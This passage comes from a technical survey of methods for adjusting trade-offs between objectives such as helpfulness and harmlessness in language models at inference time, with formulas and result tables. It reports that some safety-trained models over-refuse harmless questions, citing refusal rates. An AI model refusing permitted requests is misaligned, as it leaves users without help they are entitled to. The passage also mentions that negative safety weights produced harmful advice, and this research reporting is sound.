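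The paper's headline figure is a 12.8% gain in overall reward over parameter merging. It was measured on PPO models in the helpful assistant task, with equal weights on all three objectives.

For the safety task, Shi and colleagues trained models on 10,000 BeaverTails pairs, labeled once for the better answer and once for the safer one. They repeated the experiment with four penalties: KL, Jensen-Shannon and two α-divergences. MODPO applies only to the KL version, where it did slightly better than MOD, but for three objectives it needs 66 models compared with MOD's 3.

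The same experiment showed a risk of using negative trade-off weights, which the formula allows as long as all the weights sum to 1. Moving from w = (1, 0) to (4, −3) raised the helpfulness score from 7.28 to 8.68 but lowered the harmlessness score from −8.26 to −13.78. At (5, −4), the mixed model gave enthusiastic advice about burning down a house. Giving a safety-trained model a negative weight can therefore produce harmful output, so a service that offers this control should reject negative values.

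In the instruction-following test, the three models had different specialities and sizes. MOD can combine them as long as they use the same tokenizer.

| Model, or w for (coding, safety, general quality) | Coding | Mathematics | General reasoning | Toxic output (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding model, 7B | 41.7 | 33.0 | 49.1 | 5.0 |
| Safety model, 13B | 26.2 | 45.5 | 48.3 | 0 |
| General quality model, 13B | 27.4 | 49.5 | 49.4 | 1.1 |
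| (0.33, 0.33, 0.34) | 22.0 | 48.5 | 55.7 | 0.01 |
| (0.57, 0.1, 0.33) | 35.4 | 49.0 | 55.0 | 0.6 |
| (0.75, 0.1, 0.15) | 45.1 | 44.0 | 53.0 | 0.6 |

The mixture in the last row does 7.9% to 33.3% better than the coding model on reasoning, mathematics and coding, and produces almost no toxic output. This comparison favors the mixture, because the coding model is about half the size of the other two models, both of which beat the mixture at mathematics. At roughly equal trade-off weights, the mixture writes worse code than any of its components. The derivation does not apply here, because models of different sizes cannot share a reference model. The three weights are mixing proportions that someone has to tune by testing.

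Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis ignores the approximation errors of a neural network, because it treats each response's probability as freely adjustable. They also note that combining predictions token by token may lower quality.

MOD also needs more memory and computation for each added objective. Storing the single-objective models as LoRA adapters on a shared base model saves memory, but the predictions still require a separate pass for each adapter. In *MATO*, Luo, Vu and colleagues (2026) measured 0.12 seconds per token for MOD and 0.05 for a single model retrained with multi-objective RLHF.

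### Rewards for individual tokens

Another way to adjust the trade-off is to bring back the separate reward that DPO removed. In the formula for the best policy, the reward adds r/β to the log probability under the reference model. A developer can therefore leave the model that writes the text, called the base model, unchanged and apply the reward during generation.

An ordinary reward model scores finished responses, but guiding generation requires a score for each possible next token. ARGS, an earlier method, applies the reward model to the unfinished text, but reward models trained on complete responses score unfinished ones inaccurately. Transfer-Q continues the text after each candidate token and scores the continuation, which is slow.

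Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, avoid both problems by using a second language model as the reward model. Its reward for a response is the log probability it assigns, which is already a sum over tokens:

$$r(x,y) = \sum_{t} \log \pi_r(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

They train π_r on preference pairs with a loss that looks like DPO's without the reference model. They also prove that log π_r can represent any reward r up to a constant for each prompt, because the log probability of the distribution proportional to e^r differs from r only by such a constant. As in DPO, this constant doesn't affect the preference between two responses to the same prompt.

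With one of these reward models per objective, the probability of the next token is

$$\tilde\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \prod_{i=1}^{n} \pi_r^{(i)}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})^{w_i/\beta}$$

In the running example, the helpfulness reward model would assign A, B and C probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Multiplying these by the reference probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 and normalising gives 0.697, 0.256 and 0.047, the same helpfulness policy as before. Unlike in MOD, the reference model's contribution is now separate, so both w and β can be adjusted at inference time, and the same reward models can guide a different base model.

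#### GenARM compared with DPO

For the single-objective comparison, Xu and colleagues trained GenARM and DPO on HH-RLHF, starting from the same 7-billion-parameter model. GPT-4 preferred GenARM's answer on 48.0% of 300 prompts and DPO's on 45.1%, with the rest tied. ARGS beat DPO on 24.4% of prompts, and Transfer-Q beat DPO on 31.0%. Generating 128 tokens took 7.3 seconds with GenARM, 7.7 with ARGS and 131 with Transfer-Q. Training GenARM's reward model took about 4% longer than training an ordinary one.

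A small reward model can also guide a large base model. Xu and colleagues used GenARM with a 7-billion-parameter reward model to guide the SFT versions of Tülu 2 at three sizes, then compared the results with the DPO versions. On AlpacaEval 2, GenARM beat DPO at 7 billion parameters and nearly matched it at 13 billion. At 70 billion, it recovered more than 70% of DPO's improvement over SFT without further training of the 70-billion-parameter model. When the outputs were compared with GPT-4's answers, that share fell to between 50% and just over 60%, depending on whether the score corrected for length.

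GenARM trained reward models on the helpfulness and harmlessness labels of a 10,000-pair SafeRLHF dataset and used them to guide Alpaca-7B. GPT-4 compared the guided model's answers to 500 prompts with the unguided model's. GenARM achieved better trade-offs between helpfulness and harmlessness than merged DPO models did, and similar ones to multi-objective reinforcement learning.

The exponents in this experiment did not sum to 1. Xu and colleagues varied the helpfulness exponent from 0 to 1 and the harmlessness exponent from 5 to 0. This is legitimate, but it means a setting of (0.5, 0.5) has no fixed meaning until someone puts the two reward models on a common scale. *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* (2026) likewise starts from one token-level reward model per objective and requires only that the user's weights be non-negative. In GenARM's formula, doubling all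 the weights has the same effect as halving β, so they would control the strength of the guidance as well as the balance between objectives.

#### One reward model for every balance

GenARM runs the base model and every reward model at each step. Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *PARM*, replace the separate reward models with one whose parameters depend on w. PARM adds a correction to each of the network's parameter matrices it adapts:

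$$\theta(w) = \theta_0 + s\,\big[B_1 W_1 A_1 + B_2\, W_2(w)\, A_2\big]$$

θ₀ is the original matrix and s a scaling constant. The narrow matrices A and B work as in LoRA. W₁ is the same for every user, while a small linear layer computes W₂ from the trade-off weights. Each training step draws a random w, computes the loss on each objective's labels, and minimises the sum of the losses weighted by w. During generation, the base model's probability for each token is multiplied by the reward model's probability to the power 1/β.

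*UniARM* (Xie, Ban and colleagues, 2026) uses the same generation rule as PARM but changes how w enters the network. It computes one set of features for all objectives, then rescales and shifts them according to w, instead of adding a separate correction for w.

Both papers compared these methods on the SafeRLHF data with Alpaca-7B, and both included MOD. They measured hypervolume, the area enclosed by a front, which grows as the front moves outwards or covers a wider range. They also measured the average weighted reward, using the w that each model received.

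| Method | Hypervolume, PARM paper | Weighted reward, PARM paper | Hypervolume, UniARM paper | Weighted reward, UniARM paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter merging | 69.79 | 1.40 | 68.54 | 1.61 |
| MOD | 89.96 | 2.15 | 88.73 | 2.36 |
| GenARM | 99.34 | 0.80 | 97.68 | 1.78 |
| PARM | 113.38 | 2.59 | 108.95 | 2.75 |
| UniARM | – | – | 129.16 | 3.58 |

Lin and colleagues used DPO models for parameter merging and MOD, so the first two rows support MOD's advantage for DPO models. GenARM has a larger hypervolume than MOD but a lower weighted reward in both papers. Its outputs covered a good range of balances, but they scored worse on average than MOD's for a requested balance.

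Lin and colleagues attribute GenARM's low score to training the reward models separately. In theory, separate training should not matter, since accurate rewards add up correctly however they were learned. Errors in the two models, mismatched scales or the token-level approximation are more likely causes. PARM scored higher even though it is trained on a weighted sum of losses, which makes its target slightly wrong. At this scale, estimation error seems to matter more than the difference between votes and rewards.

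UniARM partly corrects PARM's target. It keeps the separate losses but adds one on pairs relabelled by the weighted sum of two reward models' scores. Removing the added loss lowered hypervolume from 129.16 to 123.53, so most of the gain over PARM came from the new architecture. The reward models that supplied the labels also scored the final answers, which may have inflated UniARM's results.

The time PARM saves in practice depends on the size of the reward model, although the saving should be proportional to the number of objectives. With three objectives and 1.1-billion-parameter reward models guiding a 7-billion-parameter base model, GenARM took 48.4 seconds to generate 512 tokens and PARM took 39.0. When Xie and colleagues used 7-billion-parameter reward models with a 13-billion-parameter base model, GenARM took 18.6 seconds to generate 128 tokens, while PARM and UniARM each took 8.7.

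MOD has its own version for large base models. Shi and colleagues propose training small single-objective models from a small reference model, then applying their log ratios to the large model:

$$\pi(y_t) \propto \pi_{\text{large}}(y_t) \prod_{i=1}^{n} \left[\frac{\pi_i^{\text{small}}(y_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\text{small}}(y_t)}\right]^{w_i}$$

Lin and colleagues tested this with 7-billion-parameter DPO models guiding Alpaca-65B. The method reached a hypervolume of 96.57, compared with 114.76 for GenARM and 121.73 for PARM, but its weighted reward was again higher than GenARM's (2.94 compared with 1.81). It was also the slowest method in the three-objective test, taking 59.0 seconds, probably because the small reference model also has to run.

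### Rewards from a description of the objective

All these methods need preference labels for each objective. MATO, the method of Luo and colleagues, needs only a description such as "use concise language". It runs the same model with and without the description and treats the difference as a reward:

$$\hat r_i(y_t) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}, c_i)}{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

where c_i is the description of objective i. Before choosing each token, MATO takes these steps:

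1. It adds up each objective's rewards over the text so far, giving a total R_i.
2. It lowers the trade-off weights of objectives that are doing well and raises the others.
3. It multiplies the predictions made under the separate descriptions, using the new trade-off weights as exponents, and multiplies the result by the prediction made with all the descriptions in one prompt.
4. It makes up to 80 small updates to this distribution, pushing it further from the model's unprompted prediction.

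The rule in step 2 is

$$w_i' = \frac{w_i\, e^{-R_i/\tau}}{\sum_j w_j\, e^{-R_j/\tau}}$$

where τ controls how closely the new trade-off weights follow the user's choice. With τ = 1, w = (0.5, 0.5) and totals of 2 and 1, the new values are about (0.27, 0.73), which helps the neglected objective catch up.

This rule can also counteract the user's choice. Someone who sets w = (0.8, 0.2) wants the first objective to do better, but with the same totals of 2 and 1, MATO changes the weights to about (0.60, 0.40). If the first objective leads by 1.4, the weights become (0.5, 0.5). The totals grow as the response gets longer, so a large lead can build up even if each token contributes little. Raising τ reduces the effect. Luo and colleagues note that how to add up the rewards needs further study.

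MATO was tested on 945 questions, each with four equally weighted preferences, and GPT-4o rated every answer from 1 to 5 on each preference. The table gives the share of answers that scored at least 3 on all four.

| Method | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No description | 43% | 34% |
| All descriptions in the prompt | 70% | 66% |
| OPAD, the best earlier method | 74% | 68% |
| MATO | 75% | 73% |

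Most of the improvement came from describing the preferences in the prompt. The four preferences always had equal trade-off weights, so this test measures how well MATO satisfies several requests at once, not whether its trade-off setting works.

A smaller test varied the balance between helpfulness and humour in steps of 0.2. MATO produced a better front than prompting or OPAD, whose results did not spread evenly as w changed. The trained methods, including MOD, gave smoother fronts but generally lower rewards, and Luo and colleagues found them more prone to exploiting weaknesses in the reward models. MATO takes 0.16 seconds per token, slightly more than MOD. Running MATO's prompts in parallel reduced this to between 0.12 and 0.15 seconds. MATO also needs no training, while MOD's models took 131 hours to train.

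*REAR* (2026) also derives a reward by comparing a model's predictions with and without a description of the preference. It splits the reward into a part concerning the question and a part concerning the preference, so that a user can strengthen the preference part. It uses the resulting reward to choose among candidates in best-of-N sampling and tree search instead of changing individual token probabilities.

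### Scorers for finished responses

Best-of-N sampling needs a scorer for each objective, which normally means running additional models. Direct Preference Heads, which Hadji-Kyriacou and Arandjelović (2024) introduced in *Would I Lie To You?*, let the language model score its own answers. After the last token of a response, the model's final layer contains a list of numbers, h, that summarises the text. A small added network f transforms h, and a learned vector v turns the result into a score:

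$$r(x,y) = f(h) \cdot v$$

They trained the head on preference pairs together with a noise-tolerant version of DPO. The head added 19 million parameters to a 551-million-parameter model. Choosing answers by the head's score instead of the DPO model's own log probabilities raised the average from 57.1% to 60.2% on a set of commonsense tests and from 61.6% to 62.5% on reading comprehension. These tests mostly supply the possible answers, so they do not measure how well the head would choose among responses generated by the model. With the language model frozen, heads trained on Qwen 1.5 models did worse at reading comprehension than the models' own log probabilities.

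Hadji-Kyriacou and Arandjelović suggest that the same features could also reveal qualities such as helpfulness, humour and toxicity, but leave this to future work. If a developer trained one head per objective, best-of-N sampling would work for any w with very little computation beyond generating the N responses.

The training loss would need to change first, because the one they favour pushes the score of every preferred response towards 2.2 and that of every rejected response towards −2.2. A catastrophic answer can therefore score about the same on harmlessness as a mildly risky one, much as with pooled labels. A head can also only score the candidates it is given, so if all N are harmful, the user still gets one of them.

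*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026) presents ICRM, a reward model that can be adjusted at inference time. ICRM takes example preference pairs as part of its input and judges new responses by the standard those examples suggest. For each response it produces a utility u and a confidence s. The utilities replace the rewards in the Bradley-Terry formula, and the confidence scores determine how certain the resulting estimate is. A user can change the standard by supplying different examples, without changing the model's parameters.

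One test of ICRM mixed examples that favoured answering harmless requests with examples that favoured refusing dangerous ones. As the share of the first group rose from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, the model became steadily better at recognising when to answer and worse at recognising when to refuse. Another test reversed a fraction of the example labels and measured how often ICRM followed the reversed standard on moral dilemmas. This rate differed from the fraction of reversed labels by an average of 0.099 with 8 examples and 0.076 with 64. The proportion of examples is therefore a fairly accurate control, but it specifies a share of votes, as pooled training labels do, rather than trade-off weights.

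ICRM's accuracy on RM-Bench, a test of reward models, rose from 60.5% with 1 example to 70.8% with 64. An ordinary fixed reward model scored 70.2%, so ICRM's advantage is that it can be adjusted. When the examples favoured harmful or dishonest answers, ICRM followed those too, with up to 89% accuracy.

Hong and colleagues tested ICRM as a judge and as a source of rewards for reinforcement learning, but did not test it for guiding generation. Because ICRM scores whole responses, the natural way to use it at inference time is best-of-N sampling, with the example pairs added to the input for every candidate.

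## Combining several models' parameters

MOD runs all the single-objective models for each token, so the compute it needs grows with the number of objectives. Merging combines the models before generation starts. A developer trains one DPO model per objective, adds their parameters together in chosen proportions, and runs the result as one network of the original size. Generation then takes no more compute than with an ordinary DPO model. However, the algebra behind MOD applies to probabilities and holds only approximately for parameters.

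### Averaging the parameters

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, proposed the simplest version. They train a separate copy of one starting model on each reward, then average the copies:

$$\theta(c) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i\, \theta_i, \qquad c_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i = 1$$

Here θ_i stands for the parameters of the model trained on objective i, and the c_i are merging coefficients. A developer can set c equal to the trade-off weights w, or try several values of c on validation prompts and keep the one with the highest weighted reward. Both methods came close to the best available result in an image captioning test.

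Rame and colleagues trained their language models with PPO. Zhou and colleagues used DPO instead, as a baseline for MODPO, and called the method DPO soups. They trained one model on harmlessness labels and another on helpfulness labels, then interpolated between the two models' parameters.

It is not obvious that this should work, since a network's output is a highly nonlinear function of its parameters. Averaging does fail for networks trained from scratch. Fine-tuned copies of one model are different because their parameters usually stay close together. Let θ₀ be the starting parameters and τ_i = θ_i − θ₀ the change made by training on objective i. For small changes, the logits h are nearly linear in τ:

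$$h(x;\, \theta_0 + \tau) \approx h(x;\, \theta_0) + J(x)\,\tau$$

J(x) is the Jacobian, the matrix of each logit's rate of change with respect to each parameter. When the coefficients sum to 1, the merged model's logits under this approximation equal the weighted average of the separate models' logits, which is what MOD computes. In the captioning test, averaging the predictions did better than averaging the parameters but took twice the computation.

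Rame and colleagues base the method on two working hypotheses. The first is linear mode connectivity, which means that a merged model's score on each reward is at least the average of the separate models' scores. If two models score 9 and 3 for helpfulness, the model midway between them should score at least 6. The second is that the merged models trace out the Pareto front. They prove that both hypotheses hold approximately in a simplified setting where each reward is a quadratic function of the parameters, but rely on experiments for real networks.

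With LLaMA-7B, they merged one model trained to write complete summaries with another trained to write factual ones. They compared the resulting front with one from multi-objective RLHF, which needs a training run for every point, by measuring the area between each front and an ideal point, where smaller is better. Merging scored 0.367 on news articles, against 0.340 for multi-objective RLHF, and 1.176 on Reddit posts, against 1.186. Merging therefore came close to matching multi-objective RLHF with only two training runs. Their assistant experiments are weaker evidence because all the reward models scored whether an answer was adequate, which left little room for the scores to conflict.

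Merged DPO models have done less well. They performed worse than MODPO in Zhou and colleagues' safety experiment and had the smallest hypervolume in both SafeRLHF comparisons described earlier.

### When no average is the best policy

Shi and colleagues prove that the best policy for a given w is not always one of the averages. Their counterexample for the KL penalty has three objectives and three responses that are equally likely under the reference model. Objective i gives a reward of 1 to response i and 0 to the other two, and β is 1.

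In this tiny network, the logit for each response is the product of one parameter in the first layer and one in the second. In the model for objective i, both parameters for response i are 1 and all the others are 0. Averaging multiplies both parameters by c_i, so the logit becomes c_i² instead of c_i. Here is the result for w = (0, 1/3, 2/3).

| Policy | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
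| Best policy for w | 0.230 | 0.321 | 0.448 |
| Merged model with c = w | 0.272 | 0.304 | 0.424 |

The merged model shifts in the right direction but not far enough. Matching the best policy would take coefficients of at least 0, 0.577 and 0.816, which sum to 1.39. Allowing larger sums would fix this example, but a developer would have no reason to guess that the right coefficients are the square roots of the trade-off weights. Shi and colleagues warn that even where suitable coefficients c exist, their relation to the weights w can be complicated.

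In another test, Shi and colleagues used a symmetry in attention layers. These layers compare tokens by multiplying two sets of parameters, called queries and keys, so reversing the sign of both leaves the output unchanged. They reversed both signs in the last two layers of a T5-Large model trained for relevance, then merged it with one trained for factuality. The merged models became noticeably worse, although each component model behaved exactly as before. Ordinary fine-tuning from a shared checkpoint is unlikely to flip signs this way. The test illustrates why the shared checkpoint matters, because merging requires the same parameter to do the same job in every model.

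At the other extreme, if the models differ only in their final linear layer, merging and MOD are identical. In practice, the gap between them lies between these extremes. MOD did better overall in the three-objective assistant test, but merging had the higher weighted reward at three of the ten mixed settings, all with a trade-off weight of at least 0.4 on helpfulness.

Negative coefficients are riskier. With the DPO safety models, the merged model stopped producing meaningful text once the coefficient on the safety model reached −2. With coefficients of (5, −4), it repeated a single word.

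### Preference Vector

Liang, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, train two DPO models per objective instead of one. The method has three steps:

1. Train one model on the normal preference pairs and another on the same pairs with the labels swapped, both from the same SFT checkpoint.
2. Subtract the second model's parameters from the first's to get a preference vector for that objective.
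3. Multiply each vector by a coefficient and add the results to the SFT checkpoint.

For helpfulness and harmlessness, this gives

$$\phi_i = \theta_i^{+} - \theta_i^{-}, \qquad \theta(c) = \theta_0 + c_{\text{help}}\,\phi_{\text{help}} + c_{\text{harm}}\,\phi_{\text{harm}}$$

where θ⁺ comes from the normal labels and θ⁻ from the swapped ones. The coefficients need not sum to 1, so they control strength as well as balance. Under the Bradley-Terry model, swapping the labels reverses the sign of the reward, and the ratio between the two ideal policies is proportional to e^{2r/β}. If merging behaved like mixing logits, a coefficient of 1 would therefore correspond to a strength setting of λ = 2 for that objective. Setting both coefficients to 1, as Liang and colleagues do by default, would correspond to λ = 4 for the equally weighted reward.

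#### What the swapped labels add

In this ideal case the second model is redundant, because its change from the checkpoint is the exact opposite of the first model's. In real training runs the two changes were only partly opposed, with a cosine similarity between −0.47 and −0.71, where −1 means exactly opposite directions.

Using both models also gave better scores than adding only the changes from the normal labels. On Llama-3.1-8B, helpfulness rose from 1.45 to 2.00 and harmlessness from 1.27 to 3.25. Both scores also rose on the other two models, though the gain in helpfulness on Llama-3.2-3B was negligible. Liang and colleagues take this as evidence that the swapped labels contribute something new. But subtracting a roughly opposite vector makes the total change longer. If the two changes are equally long, these cosines make the total 1.7 to 1.85 times as long as either one. Some of the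 gain may therefore come from a larger step, and a fair test would give the single-model version a larger coefficient.

#### Results on three models

Liang and colleagues trained on SafeRLHF data and compared their method with four others. Two of these, rewarded soups and Safe-RLHF, use reinforcement learning. Rewarded soups is here an equal mix of two PPO models, and Safe-RLHF maximises helpfulness subject to a limit on harm. BFPO builds a ranking of helpful and safe responses into a DPO-style loss. "Safe-first" DPO uses the helpfulness label only when both responses are safe. Separate preference models scored the answers, and higher scores are better in every column.

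| Method | Llama-3.2-3B, helpful | Llama-3.2-3B, harmless | Llama-3.1-8B, helpful | Llama-3.1-8B, harmless | Mistral-7B, helpful | Mistral-7B, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soups | 0.46 | 4.76 | 1.81 | 5.57 | −1.81 | 2.90 |
| Safe-RLHF | 0.94 | 5.04 | 1.58 | 5.44 | −3.69 | 1.69 |
| BFPO | 1.01 | −1.58 | 0.74 | −1.59 | 0.45 | −1.52 |
| Safe-first DPO | 0.89 | −0.17 | 0.72 | −0.45 | 0.38 | −0.47 |
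| Preference Vector | 1.39 | 3.59 | 2.00 | 3.25 | 1.34 | 2.47 |

Preference Vector was the most helpful method on all three models and far more harmless than the other DPO methods. But rewarded soups was more harmless than Preference Vector on all three models, and Safe-RLHF was more harmless than it on both Llama models. GPT-4o also rated Preference Vector the most helpful and rewarded soups the most harmless on every model.

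Volunteers also ranked the answers to 100 questions. Preference Vector won 77.5% of pairwise comparisons on helpfulness, ahead of BFPO at 52.3%. On harmlessness it won 52.2%, behind rewarded soups at 58.6% and Safe-RLHF at 55.0%.

The reinforcement learning methods may lead on harmlessness partly because their models refuse too much. GPT-4o rated how much each Llama-3.1-8B model refused 817 harmless questions, from 0 to 1. The average was 0.19 for rewarded soups and 0.21 for Safe-RLHF, compared with 0.10 for Preference Vector and about 0.07 for the other two DPO methods. When Liang and colleagues built preference vectors from PPO models instead, harmlessness on Llama-3.1-8B rose to 5.93, higher than any score in the table, but the refusal score rose to 0.70. Helpfulness also rose, to 2.47, so the preference models evidently didn't penalise refusals much.

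DPO vectors are also more reproducible than PPO vectors. On Llama-3.1-8B, helpfulness vectors from three random seeds had an average cosine similarity of 0.999 with DPO and 0.257 with PPO. The separate PPO models were quite similar across seeds, at 0.925 for normal labels and 0.874 for swapped ones. This suggests that PPO training moved the parameters in much the same direction with either set of labels, so subtracting one model from the other left mostly noise.

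Training all four DPO models took 4 hours, compared with 31 for rewarded soups and 19 for Safe-RLHF. BFPO and safe-first DPO each took 1 hour, but they need another training run for each new balance.

#### Scaling the vectors

Liang and colleagues tested this control on Llama-3.1-8B by varying each coefficient from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.5. The two preference scores changed smoothly and in the expected directions. They conflicted little, perhaps because the helpfulness and harmlessness vectors point partly the same way, with a cosine similarity of about 0.4. Mild trade-offs appeared in a finer test of coefficients between 0.5 and 1.5.

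When both coefficients were raised together, preference scores were highest with the coefficients near 1, and accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, held up as long as the coefficients stayed within a moderate range. Liang and colleagues have no principled way to choose the coefficients and recommend testing a range of values on validation data.

A negative coefficient reverses an objective, which is useful for verbosity because some users want more and others less. For harmlessness, it carries the same kind of risk as a negative trade-off weight in MOD. The recipe also involves deliberately training a harmful model to obtain θ⁻, so a developer who uses it has to keep that model secure.

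#### Adding new preferences

Adding an objective requires only a new pair of DPO models. Liang and colleagues added two objectives on Llama-3.2-3B, emotionally supportive counselling and honesty about the limits of the model's knowledge.

| Vectors added to the SFT model | Helpful | Harmless | Counselling | Honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | −2.27 | −4.57 | −1.58 |
| Helpful, harmless | 1.39 | 3.59 | −1.92 | −1.17 |
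| Helpful, harmless, counselling | 1.04 | 2.91 | 6.49 | −1.86 |
| Helpful, harmless, honesty | 2.27 | 3.37 | −2.60 | 0.35 |
| All four | 1.01 | 2.67 | 6.10 | −0.07 |

With all four vectors added, every score is higher than the SFT model's. But the vectors' effects are not independent. Adding the counselling vector to the first two pushed honesty below its starting value, while adding the honesty vector instead raised helpfulness from 1.39 to 2.27. Liang and colleagues computed an interference score from the overlap between the vectors' main directions, which was 0.41 for the first two vectors and 2.33 for all four.

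### Tangent-Space DPO

Preference Vector hopes that changes in parameters will add up. Tangent-Space DPO, or TS-DPO, which Erdogan proposes, replaces the network with a version in which they must. It treats the first-order expansion as the model itself:

$$h_{\text{lin}}(x;\, \tau) = h(x;\, \theta_0) + J(x)\,\tau$$

The starting parameters θ₀ stay frozen, and DPO trains only the update direction τ. Because J(x) is always evaluated at θ₀, the output is exactly linear in τ. The developer trains one direction for each objective and combines them:

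$$h_{\text{lin}}(x;\, c_1\tau_1 + c_2\tau_2) = h(x;\, \theta_0) + c_1\, J(x)\,\tau_1 + c_2\, J(x)\,\tau_2$$

When c₁ + c₂ = 1, these are exactly the logits that MOD would compute from the two linearised models. Shi and colleagues' counterexample no longer applies, because it depends on multiplying parameters from different layers. The token-level error remains, along with any loss from making the model linear.

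The Jacobian has a column for every parameter, so it is far too large to store. Software can compute the product J(x)τ without forming the matrix, using an operation called a Jacobian-vector product.

#### The experiment

Erdogan trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on two objectives, with 6,000 preference pairs for each. The helpfulness pairs came from UltraFeedback and the verbosity pairs from HelpSteer2, where the less verbose answer was preferred. One baseline used ordinary DPO on each objective separately and added the two parameter changes to the starting model. The other, mixed-data DPO, trained one model on all 12,000 pairs.

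The first measurement, pairwise accuracy, is how often a model gives the preferred response in a held-out pair a higher average log probability per token than the other response. The second is a reward model's scores for generated answers to 100 prompts. The table shows the results of raising the brevity coefficient to 5 while keeping the helpfulness coefficient at 1.

| Brevity coefficient | Helpfulness accuracy, ordinary merging | Helpfulness accuracy, TS-DPO | Brevity accuracy, ordinary merging | Brevity accuracy, TS-DPO | Verbosity of answers, ordinary merging | Verbosity of answers, TS-DPO |
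|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.8% | 78.5% | 28.1% | 30.7% | 49.5 | 55.1 |
| 0.5 | 41.4% | 79.7% | 47.1% | 34.3% | 49.4 | 58.8 |
| 1 | 41.9% | 79.2% | 44.4% | 36.5% | 50.1 | 59.7 |
| 2 | 44.0% | 77.3% | 44.6% | 40.6% | 24.4 | 51.7 |
| 5 | 44.9% | 73.9% | 43.7% | 41.9% | 10.0 | 20.6 |

Ordinary merging quickly becomes unstable. Adding half the brevity change cuts helpfulness accuracy from 80% to 41%, which is worse than guessing. Accuracy stayed between 71% and 80% when the coefficients summed to 1, so it starts to fall soon after the total exceeds 1. Generated answers deteriorate later, with the helpfulness reward dropping sharply from 50.1 to 39.2 between coefficients of 1.5 and 2. With TS-DPO, the reward declines gradually. At about the same verbosity, 24, it is 46.6, compared with 39.2 for ordinary merging.

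The TS-DPO control has a serious flaw, though, because raising the brevity coefficient from 0 to 1 makes the answers longer, the opposite of what the user asked for. They become shorter than at the start only at a coefficient of 2. Brevity accuracy rises steadily over the same range, so the model learns to rank existing answers by brevity before it learns to write shorter ones. Even at 5, the model ranks the more verbose response higher in most pairs.

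Erdogan reports that TS-DPO gave better combinations of helpfulness and brevity than mixed-data DPO at every learning rate plotted. The mixed-data runs differed in learning rate but not in data proportions, so the comparison doesn't include a set of models trained for different balances of the two.

#### How much weight the results can bear

The evidence comes from one 1-billion-parameter model and two objectives, with reward scores based on 100 prompts. Those scores are also inconsistent. The ordinary model with only the helpfulness change appears in three sweeps, with helpfulness rewards of 31.5, 50.5 and 51.3. Erdogan used greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, so the same model should give the same answers each time. At least one entry is probably wrong or mislabelled. The pairwise accuracies for that model agree to within 0.2 percentage points, so the evidence of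 instability in ordinary merging is more reliable than the reward comparisons.

TS-DPO also loses much of the computational saving that motivates merging. Every forward pass must compute the Jacobian-vector product as well as the base model's output, and Erdogan's implementation does not use the key-value cache, so long answers are slow to generate. Training took about 3.5 hours per objective on one V100 GPU, compared with 2.5 for ordinary DPO. Adding the trained directions to the original network would restore normal generation speed, but the outputs would no longer add up exactly.

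### Practical choices

All the models must start from the same checkpoint, not merely share an architecture. Updating that checkpoint means retraining every model trained from it. Using the same β, learning rate and amount of data for each objective also helps, because a coefficient of 1 applies the full change from that objective's training run, and a longer run can produce a larger change.

The safest coefficients for a plain average are between 0 and 1 and sum to 1. Preference Vector worked with both coefficients at 1, while Erdogan's ordinary DPO models failed at 1 and 0.5, so a range that is safe for one set of models may not be safe for another. Before letting users adjust the coefficients, a developer should test a range of them by checking generated answers, not pairwise accuracy alone.

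When vectors interfere, adding one can lower the score on another's objective, or a score can reverse direction partway through a sweep. Repeated words in the output and falling scores on general knowledge suggest that the coefficients are too large. MOD is a useful check on plain averages because it can use the same trained models. If MOD gives a good balance at some w and the merged model doesn't, the problem comes from the merging rather than the preference data.

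Liang and colleagues report that re-merging takes seconds and needs no GPU, so it is practical for one user. Serving many users is harder because each setting produces a different set of parameters. At two bytes per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter model takes 14 gigabytes, so storing all 66 settings for three objectives weighted in steps of 0.1 would take 924 gigabytes. Requests with different settings also cannot share one merged copy in memory.

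LoRA offers a way round this. Each objective's change to a parameter matrix is then a product of two narrow matrices, B_iA_i. A service can leave the base matrix W alone and compute each layer's output as

$$W x + \sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i\, B_i (A_i x)$$

This gives the same result as adding the changes to W. It takes a little extra computation, but each request in a batch can have its own coefficients. Averaging the A matrices and the B matrices separately gives a different result, because multiplying the averages creates terms such as B₁A₂ that neither training run produced. Even with the correct sum, the developer has to check for interference, because these adapters learned their objectives separately rather than jointly.

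## Training one model to take the trade-off as an input

A conditioned model is a single policy π(y | x, w), with one set of parameters, that takes the trade-off weights w as part of its input. It learns its objectives together, over many values of w, so a user can later choose a balance the model was trained on instead of one assembled from separately trained parts.

Most DPO models already give shorter answers when a user asks them to be brief, so it may seem enough to write the desired balance into the prompt, without any special training.

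### What ordinary prompts can control

The instruction "Be 70% helpful and 30% harmless" asks for a point on a scale, while "Be brief" only gives a direction. Ordinary instruction data contains little from which a model could learn how a 70% helpful response differs from a 60% helpful one.

There is little direct evidence on whether a model needs training to follow a trade-off stated in its prompt. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) started the prompt with percentages, such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", followed by a description of each objective. Before Llama-2-7B was trained to follow the percentages, changing them barely changed its responses. After they trained it on one pair of objectives, its responses on a different pair covered four to five times as wide a range as the baseline's. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and a current model would probably respond more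 to the same prompt.

In the MATO tests, which used newer models, describing preferences in the prompt helped the models satisfy them, but the resulting trade-offs were unevenly spread. Prompting seems better at adding a quality to a response than at controlling how much of it appears.

A DPO model will learn to follow an instruction about the trade-off if the preference labels change with the instruction. Ordinary preference data rarely includes such labels, so the developer has to create them.

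### Asking for target scores

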